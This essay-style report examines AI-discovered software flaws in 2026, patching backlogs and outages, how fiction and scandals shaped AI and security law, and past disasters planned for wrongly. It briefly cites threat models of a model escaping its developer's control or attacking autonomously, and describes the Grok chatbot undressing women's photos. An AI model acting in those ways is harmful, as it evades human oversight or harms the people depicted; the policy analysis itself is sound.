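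That pattern makes a good ranking more valuable. If the invented team's list grew at the rates Garrity found, it would contain 1,450 flaws, 870 of them severe, and attackers would use 55. If the team made 100 fixes in order of severity, it would catch about five of those 55, compared with seven before the list grew. The same amount of work would protect the team less, mostly because of added flaws that attackers would never use.

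AI-found flaws don't seem to be especially dangerous. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same proportion as for all flaws. In July he concluded that AI discovery of flaws was having a real but modest impact and was overhyped. He also warned that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so they have had little time to use the many flaws published after April. Recorded Future (2026) likewise found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year extended existing methods.

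Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI mainly to study patches and work out how to attack organisations that hadn't installed them, because this was easier than finding zero-days. That supports Lim's view of what attackers were doing. It also supports the reply to her, since every flaw defenders find and patch gives such attackers something new to study.

### The backlog in open-source software

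In Anthropic's own project, repairs slowed down in open-source software. By 22 May the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in software they maintained themselves. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

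Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. His figure of 0.8 percent makes the project look worse than it was, because nobody had yet reported about 90 percent of the findings to the maintainers who would have to fix them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. By either count, people were checking and repairing flaws far more slowly than the model was finding them.

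Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers may play down faults in their own work, but outside reviewers confirmed only 62 percent of the high or critical ratings that Mythos had given an earlier batch of flaws. A team that accepted the model's ratings would have a long list of supposedly urgent flaws and little help deciding which to fix first.

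The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but there is decent evidence against him on that point. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-stage attacks, and Mozilla used Mythos to find more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. His complaint about transparency is harder to answer, although publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

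### Names for the flood

In June, a joint statement from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks on advanced systems was "not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By mid-November, Hendrix and Faler had counted at least 25 names for the flood of flaws, including "vulnpocalypse", "patchmageddon" and "vulnerability tsunami".

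Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led CISA's branch for responding to vulnerabilities, disliked the apocalyptic names. At a conference in August she said that it is harder to act on a serious threat "when you give it a non-serious name" and talk as if nobody could solve it. Her worry is consistent with research on fear appeals, since people can't do much about an apocalypse in the short term. The NCSC's phrase "patch wave" is alarming too, but a manager can tell from it what is coming and roughly what to do about it.

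No one has tested whether the names changed what anyone did. Bank of America presumably hired its contractors because it had a list of flaws, regardless of what journalists called them. The names could matter more at organisations without access to Mythos, where managers had heard about the flood of flaws but had no list of their own.

### When the repairs broke things

In one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. Email stopped working, bank transactions were late and the FAA's communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication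 that the outages were connected or caused by criminals. By 24 November, US officials were blaming the push to fix vulnerabilities (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Hurried patching may not explain the whole cluster of outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a site that collects outage complaints, received 6.4 million in the United States that week. Downdetector's head of research nonetheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, while Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch.

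Some people had foreseen the risks of fixing flaws quickly. Reuters' sources warned in May that banks might have to take systems offline more often. The British authorities had asked firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". Tal Kollender of the security firm Remedio told American Banker that a hurried patch can have unknown effects, forcing staff to undo it and leave the flaw open until they get another.

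A team can compare the two dangers by expected loss. Suppose a bank could install a patch today, untested, with a 2 percent chance of an outage costing $500,000, for an expected cost of $10,000. Or it could test the patch for two weeks, which would remove the risk of an outage but leave the flaw open. If a break-in would cost $5 million, installing the patch today is the better choice when the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is above 0.2 percent.

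For a flaw on a public website that attackers are already using, the chance of a break-in might be 1 percent, which makes the expected cost of waiting $50,000. For a flaw in an internal system that nobody has attacked, it might be 0.01 percent, or $500. The bank should therefore patch the website today and test the other fix first. CISA's directive reserves its three-day deadline for cases like the website. A manager frightened by a "vulnpocalypse" who ordered staff to install everything within three days would pay $10,000 in expected outages to avoid $500 in expected break-ins for each flaw like the internal one.

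### A finding with a remedy attached

On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

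Part of the reason emerged three days later, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They judged that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

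This discovery was at least as alarming as the flaws that Mythos found, since it concerned the mathematics underneath a great deal of software at once. But it came with a much more specific remedy. The companies pointed to existing standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and explained that these would work because they rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals had larger effects when they included information that a remedy works. The companies also announced that they were bringing forward their own move to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems going earlier. In Wood and colleagues' survey, knowing others who had prepared was the best predictor of preparing.

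Replacing old cryptography is also a project that ends, whereas security teams have to keep patching for as long as people keep finding flaws. Warnings seem to work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, though a migration that takes years is very different from a one-time action like vaccination. Teams first have to find every place that uses the old methods, including suppliers' products and equipment that nobody has updated for a decade.

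The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries, with good reason, since any of these details might help an attacker. But a security team can't use the statement to decide which of its systems to move first, so it faces the ranking problem again with less information than CVSS would give it. It also has to take the finding largely on trust, although the US government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement, which gives the finding some support.

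The reassurance could also weaken the advice to migrate faster. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) led with the lack of immediate danger, though it also reported that advice. A board with many other demands on its budget might remember only that there was no emergency. But the companies would have been wrong to imply an emergency, and hurried changes to cryptography could cause outages.

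The remedy existed because governments had spent years preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, though nobody had built one yet. Lim advises policymakers to resist basing policy on speculative worst cases. If governments had applied that advice strictly to quantum computers, the standards would not have existed, and in December 2026 the companies would have had an alarming finding and no remedy to recommend.

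## How stories and scandals reach AI law

Governments had a remedy for the cryptography findings of December 2026 because specialists had already written new standards. Similarly, a shocking event can make legislators notice a problem, but what they pass often depends heavily on which proposals already exist in draft.

The political scientist John Kingdon called such occasions "focusing events" in 1984. In his theory, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, officials notice problems, specialists work on solutions and the political mood changes, all more or less independently. Now and then somebody connects a problem to a solution while politicians are willing to act, and the opportunity lasts about as long as the public and the media pay attention.

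Kingdon counted disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events. Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's co-authors, defines them more narrowly. They must be sudden and rare, do harm or reveal a danger, concentrate that harm on a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. A film that alarms a president could count as a focusing event under Kingdon's definition but not Birkland's.

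Getting from an event to a rule takes four steps.

1. *Attention.* Most disasters bring a burst of news coverage and speeches, and many bring nothing else. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that one-off events seldom change policy, and that change usually follows repeated experience of the same problem.
2. *A ready proposal.* The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get a great deal of attention but seldom change US law, partly because rival campaigners flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.
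3. *A sponsor.* Somebody with a vote or the power to sign has to adopt the proposal and spend time on it.
4. *A legal definition.* Drafters have to describe the harm in words that a court can apply. If they describe the event that frightened everyone too closely, the law may miss more common versions of the same harm.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a US air-defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) is the main account of the film's influence. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing could happen. A week later Vessey told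 him the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computers and telecommunications.

Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Other records confirm parts of the story. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) places him at Camp David on 3 June. The CIA has released an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had formed a group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, under 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question. It worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts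 foreign communications and protects the government's own.

Neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The note does say that including computers greatly changed the scope of the old policy, as one would expect if the president had just asked about computers. But the NSA also had its own reasons to want a larger role, so the papers fit Kaplan's account without proving that the film caused the directive.

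Kaplan's own evidence also shows that experts understood the threat before the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers. When the screenwriters consulted him, he assured them that their plot was plausible. Donald Latham, the directive's main author, knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could do the same to the United States. The film probably drew the attention of the president, the only person who could sign the directive.

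Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including private ones. The signed text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is narrower. It made the NSA's director "national manager" for protecting government systems, and directed the government to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private owners. An undated White House draft referred to protecting "the Nation's" systems, where the signed version has "the government's". Even so, Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency this role, and Congress passed his law overriding the directive.

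The second exaggeration is in BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*, which traces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the directive. *Computer Crime* (1986), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, gives a different history. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, and Congress passed its first computer-crime law in October 1984, only weeks after Reagan signed the directive. The office did think that publicity about hackers helped get the law passed. Some of that publicity was about real break-ins. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes congressional hearings about the Milwaukee 414s, a group of young hackers, and six House bills introduced in the same session.

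The 1984 law's definition of computer crime fit the film better than the crime figures. Ribicoff's bill had covered people who put fraudulent records into a computer or used one to steal. The 1984 law was modelled on trespass, so it punished people who gained access without permission, and only to classified, federal or financial information. Negotiators removed a clause on computer fraud across state lines. Yet security experts agreed almost unanimously that outsiders did far less damage than employees who already had permission. In late 1983, according to smoliva in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, the presenter of the American television programme *The Computer Chronicles* drew a similar contrast between nuclear war, which he called "something spectacular", and ordinary thefts of money and information.

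The dramatic story seems to have narrowed the law, but legislators might have preferred a narrow law anyway. Ribicoff's bill had failed mainly because legislators thought it gave the federal government too much power over ordinary crime, and an embezzler who used a computer was already breaking the law against embezzlement.

### *The Cobra Event* and biodefence

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. A columnist complained in MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) that the book had apparently helped inspire President Bill Clinton's request for $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, research vaccines and train local officials.

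Clinton confirmed that the book had impressed him, but in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999) he mentioned it only after a long list of other reasons: the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the former Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. He also said he had been asking his staff to think about the subject for six years, which would be well before Preston published the novel. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998), a notice for a meeting with scientists that April, also mentions his longstanding interest. Presidents like to appear far-sighted, so his account deserves some caution, but most of the attacks he listed happened before the book came out.

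Lakoff's *Unprepared* explains why a novel could be useful to people who already wanted biodefence. Security officials weren't used to thinking of disease as a weapon, and nobody could estimate the chance of a mass biological attack because there had never been one. A novel can make such an attack easy to imagine, but it can't show how likely it is. Clinton seems to have understood this problem. In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), he joked that before he had experts to cite, people thought he was "reading too many novels late at night", and he asked Americans not to expect everything in a thriller to happen within 24 hours. He also announced that he would request nearly $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, more than double the amount two years earlier.

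The columnist's main argument was about priorities. Tuberculosis killed about 3 million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million, while Ebola killed about 25 people a year. Virologists told him that the novel's virus couldn't work. A Japanese cult had also tried at least nine biological attacks, and all of them failed.

These numbers show that common diseases did far more harm, but not that the biodefence money would otherwise have been spent on them. Congress voted for it as protection for Americans, and most people who die of malaria live in Africa. Clinton replied that the new vaccines and diagnostic tools would also help against emerging diseases, so the country would benefit even if no attack came. TIME returned to the novel during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the national stockpile that began under Clinton was ordering 500 million masks. A former head of the agency that ran the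 stockpile told the magazine that the book had helped to guide Clinton's thinking. That recollection came two decades later, and the stronger claim that the novel created the stockpile goes beyond anything Clinton said.

### *Mission: Impossible* and *AI 2027*

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. He had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) reported that this villain "helped inspire" the order. The evidence is a remark by Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

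The fuller report, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly develop safety rules* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), describes months of preparation. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had met civil-society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas. Reed also described Biden's reaction to voice cloning and to fake pictures of himself and his dog. These fakes led Biden to make labelling AI content a priority, and he wanted to protect older people from callers imitating their relatives.

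The order therefore addressed both dramatic and mundane fears, but its safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. It also required developers to share safety-test results with the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold.

The most influential story about AI since then is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It follows a race to build superintelligence that ends in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Rodriguez and Cox say it reached millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in an interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't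 know, because China might not pause.

Vance's answer shows that the scenario led people at the top of government to discuss a dangerous possibility. No document links the scenario to a particular rule, and its readers haven't agreed on a remedy. Kokotajlo's team proposed one only later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which imagines a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus objects that officials had been taking a work of fiction too seriously, and reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed when one of the scenario's creators moved the date back. The later date is a problem mainly for anyone who used 2027 to justify a measure. It is not a reason to avoid preparing, especially for a policy that takes years to negotiate.

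### Lawson's argument about control

Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* examines an older genre of stories, in which a cyberattack shuts down power, banking and transport and society collapses. Lawson traces the genre to a long-standing Western fear of technology out of control. Drawing on military history and the sociology of disasters, he argues that such collapses are unrealistic and that the stories lead to bad policy, because officials who expect collapse choose control, militarisation and centralisation. He recommends basing policy on resilience, so that many organisations can absorb an attack, repair the damage and organise themselves.

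The mechanism is plausible. If an attack can destroy a country in an afternoon, there is no time for repair, so someone at the top has to prevent it. Reagan's directive fits, because he responded to a frightening question by giving an intelligence agency a leading role. Clinton's programme fits less well. He centralised coordination after finding the work scattered across 12 parts of government, but he also funded local medical teams and firefighter training, which is close to what Lawson recommends.

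The response to Claude Mythos is mixed too. British supervisors mostly told firms to repair things faster. In Washington, Bessent and Powell briefed a few bank chiefs in private. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, the meeting produced no rules and no written record. If one of those banks later suffers an attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored an undocumented warning. The article proposes that regulators give every participant a confidential written summary and require each participant's board to respond.

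Lawson wrote before any model could find thousands of unknown flaws by itself, so his judgement that doom stories are unrealistic needs more defence now than it did then. His point about remedies doesn't depend on that judgement, because water plants and small banks will still need staff who can restore their systems even if widespread attacks are likely.

### Laws written around catastrophe

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property loss. The incident must also involve a frontier model in one of a few ways,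 such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53's threshold excludes nearly all the harm that people now report. Americans' AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures came to $893 million, which would have fallen short of the threshold even if one model had caused all of them in a single incident. Fraud is already a crime, so a law about catastrophes doesn't need to cover it, but SB 53 is unlikely to make a bank's customers safer from voice cloning.

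The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act defines that risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights that spreads widely. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, concentrates on four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

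US controls on releasing models developed much faster and are harder to describe. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that Vance warned the heads of AI companies about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that the administration shifted away from its hands-off approach. A June 2026 order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

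| Rule | Who has to prepare | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Developers of models above the threshold | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
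| US release controls | A few leading AI companies | Offer early access, and delay or withdraw a model if the government insists |
| Take It Down Act | Websites and apps that host users' content | Remove sexual images that victims report, within 48 hours |

Vance worried that hospitals and water plants couldn't cope with an attack, but none of the first three rules requires them to do anything, a pattern Lawson would recognise. The argument for regulating a few developers is that delaying one model protects every hospital at once, while training staff at thousands of hospitals takes years. But the delay helps only if someone uses the time to fix the hospitals' systems.

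### Laws written around present harm

The Take It Down Act began with an ordinary case. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and other girls. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for months. Senator Ted Cruz sponsored a bill, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing such images without consent a federal crime, and it gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. Civil-liberties groups worry that people will misuse the system to remove lawful material, because platforms will have little time to check complaints.

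All four steps are easy to see here: a victim whom legislators could meet, a remedy that resembled existing procedures for removing copyrighted material, a committed senator, and a definition that covers a single image of one person. The catastrophe laws apply according to the size of a model or a disaster, so a company can fall outside them no matter how many people it harms in small ways.

The Grok scandal tested the definition within months. Around the start of 2026, X users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok, the site's chatbot, edit it to show her undressed, often in a bikini or something more revealing. The Act covers fake images that show nudity or sexual conduct and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones, which leaves out many of the bikini pictures. Platforms also didn't have to run the Act's removal system until May. Congress had written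 the criminal offence for people who publish images, so it was unclear how it would apply to a company whose own chatbot posts them.

Governments that moved quickly mostly used powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and ministers promised to bring into force a law Parliament had passed the year before that made creating such images an offence. The European Commission investigated X under its law on online platforms, asking whether the company had assessed the risks before adding Grok's new functions. The US Senate again passed a bill letting victims sue. It had first done so in 2024, after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but the House had let the bill lapse.

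The EU case offers some support for the distraction hypothesis. xAI, which makes Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code, which covers the gravest dangers. A company can evidently satisfy regulators' concerns about biological weapons on paper while its product harms thousands of women. However, xAI may have neglected those women for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, since protecting them would have meant restricting a popular feature.

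AI fraud has produced less new law than AI-generated sexual images have. In January 2024, automated calls imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered cloned voices. The commission could act quickly because it relied on the law's old definition, but its ruling mainly restricts callers and doesn't require banks to call customers back to verify requests.

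### Counting laws

The number of laws on present harms from AI kept growing after the extinction statement of May 2023, which suggests that attention to catastrophe did not displace them. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state laws on AI in the United States by the end of 2023 and 131 a year later. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose broader count includes resolutions, recorded about 100 measures in 38 states in 2025. Ballotpedia, which tracks state politics, found that 47 states had passed some law on deepfakes by then. Only California and New York had enacted laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from frontier models by the end of 2025.

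California is the best single test of whether work on catastrophic AI risk displaces work on everyday harms, because its legislature spent more time on catastrophe than any other. In the month before his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill, Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, by his office's count, including several on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risk, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots. The legislature was therefore among the busiest on everyday harms too. However, it is unusually well staffed, and a small legislature that meets for a few months a year might have had to choose between the two.

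These counts can't show how many laws would have passed without the extinction debate, because ChatGPT was raising interest in every kind of AI at the same time, as it was with the search figures that Grunewald studied. The counts also give a law that sets up a study committee the same weight as one that bans a product. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI entered the totals when the governor signed it, but legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

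The timing of AI rules may be better evidence than their number of whether dramatic risks displace everyday ones. In the EU, the duties on systemic risk began in August 2025, as planned. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for AI used in hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions by up to 16 months, to December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and businesses had also lobbied for relief. The order in which the two sets of rules arrived could be read as displacement, but it would have been the same even if nobody in Brussels had ever worried about extinction, because standards for hundreds of kinds of product take longer to write than a code for a few large developers.

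## Past disasters for which planners had prepared the wrong way

Recent laws and budgets can't show whether governments are preparing for the wrong AI dangers, because that becomes clear only after a disaster. Official inquiries into disasters involving older technologies have compared what planners expected with what happened.

Those inquiries are a biased sample. Governments order them after failures, and rarely when planners dealt with a danger in time, as they may have done with the year 2000 computer problem. Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right, so it looks easier to pick out than it was.

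### The large pipe and the small valve

In the 1970s US nuclear regulators designed their safety rules largely around one possible accident, the sudden break of a large pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it would melt if the water drained away, possibly before operators could respond. The rules therefore required emergency pumps that start automatically and a thick building to hold in any radiation.

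The Reactor Safety Study (1975), which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the government, estimated how often each kind of fault would start an accident and how often the safeguards would then fail. For example, if a large pipe broke once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, a small leak started once in 1,000 years, and the safeguards failed one time in 100 in either case, small leaks would melt a core once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as large breaks. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, ordinary disturbances such as a stopped pump, and human error were more important than large breaks. In 1978 reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the team for understating its uncertainty, but they also complained that the regulators' priorities didn't reflect this finding.

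On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

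The emergency pumps started automatically, but boiling in the system was pushing water up into a tank whose gauge the operators relied on, which made the system look too full. They had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that regulators and the industry had been so preoccupied with large pipe breaks that they assumed a plant able to survive one would also survive anything smaller. The equipment failures at Three Mile Island were "significantly less dramatic than those that had been thoroughly analyzed". A large break is over in seconds, so machines have to handle it, but a small leak can take hours, and the outcome depends on whether the operators understand what is happening.

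Framing explains more of the failure at Three Mile Island than in any of the later disasters, and the official inquiry cited it as a cause. Other things also went wrong. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got them. The control room was also badly designed, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

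Preparing for a large break was useful, since the thick building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, but planners were wrong to assume that it also covered lesser accidents. Supporters of AI rules aimed at catastrophe could similarly assume that a company able to stop a model from escaping can also stop it from harming people in ordinary ways, though the Grok scandal is a reason to doubt this.

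### Terrorism planning and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved FEMA, the emergency agency, into it. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. A House committee set up to investigate published *A Failure of Initiative* in 2006.

The committee found that most federal preparedness grants to states and cities had to have a terrorism purpose. Alabama took part in about 50 training exercises a year. Its officials said the grant rules required almost all of them to involve a terrorist threat, although they thought natural disasters were much more likely. Terry Ebbert, who ran homeland security for New Orleans, applied unsuccessfully for money to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods.

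FEMA's own teams had also declined. The agency used to have a national response team of about 125 hand-picked people who trained together. After 2002 the money for exercises ran out, and in June 2004 the agency's senior disaster coordinators warned its director, Michael Brown, that the teams were unprepared. When Katrina struck, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors.

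However, much of the terrorism money bought things that were useful in a hurricane. In 2004 the grants paid for $925 million of radio equipment that let different emergency services talk to one another, but also for $140 million of chemical protection suits. A month before Katrina, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted emergency workers to have would apply to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. An evacuation drill, for example, can teach people how to evacuate a city whether the scenario is a bomb or a storm. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the grants office, thought local officials were reading the rules too narrowly. That may be true of some, but Ebbert asked for boats and didn't get them.

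It is also unclear how much money FEMA lost. In March 2005 Brown complained to the head of DHS that his agency's basic operating budget had fallen by 14.8 percent since the merger. DHS's finance chief disputed this, saying the transferred money was either unspent or tied to work that other offices had taken over. Brown wrote before the storm, so he wasn't making excuses for it, but he was trying to win back programmes his agency had lost.

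The strongest rival explanation is the design of the flood walls. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the Army Corps of Engineers designed the system after Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965. The Corps planned for a "standard" hurricane, of a strength expected once in 200 to 300 years, and acknowledged in its plans that a larger storm could flood the city. Economists had favoured even less protection because it gave a better ratio of benefits to costs, but the Corps overrode them because lives were at stake.

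Even so, the main problem was the levees' flawed design, not the size of the storm. The walls along two of the city's canals gave way before the water reached the top. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*, the Corps acknowledged that design defects had caused most of the flooding and that its 40 years of work had produced "a system in name only". The Corps had also wanted to put floodgates on three canals, which might have prevented the main breaches, but the local boards that ran the levees and the pumps didn't get along, and the gates were never built. The design defects and the missing floodgates had nothing to do with terrorism.

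Emergency planners had expected the flood for decades, and the Corps had a plan for pumping out the city. FEMA had sponsored an exercise, Hurricane Pam, that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans. Funding for FEMA staff to attend the follow-up workshops was later cut. Time reported that the committee blamed officials at every level of government for ignoring warnings about Katrina's intensity, and for poor communication and weak leadership.

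The focus on terrorism therefore explains some of the shortage of boats and trained staff, but very little of the flood. Terrorism had taken priority over a danger that was more likely and also dramatic, so Katrina is a poor example of planners neglecting a mundane danger for a dramatic one.

Dramatic stories did more direct harm during the response. According to the governor's chief of staff, about 1,000 FEMA employees were on their way to New Orleans on 31 August, and many turned back because of security concerns. The committee found that media reports and rumours of violence had delayed federal workers in Louisiana.

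### Anthrax vaccine and masks

The US national stockpile of medical supplies began under Clinton in 1999. Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people. According to Kuiken and Gottron's (2023) briefing for Congress, *The Strategic National Stockpile*, legislators responded in 2002 by enlarging the stockpile and defining its purpose as protecting health in "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency".

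According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), the US health department committed $4.8 billion to stockpile purchases from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1 percent, was for protective equipment such as masks, and no purchase of it from 2015 to 2019 exceeded $1 million.

The table compares what was in the stockpile just before the pandemic with what officials later decided it needed to last 90 days.

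| Item | In stock, December 2019 | 90-day goal | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4% |
| Surgical or procedural masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 8% |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2% |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 168,000 | 11% |

Officials set those goals during the pandemic, so they weren't in place in 2019. But the price of masks didn't cause the earlier shortage. If an N95 respirator cost a dollar in ordinary times, the missing 287 million would have cost about 8 percent of what the department spent on anthrax and smallpox over those seven years, not counting storage and replacement.

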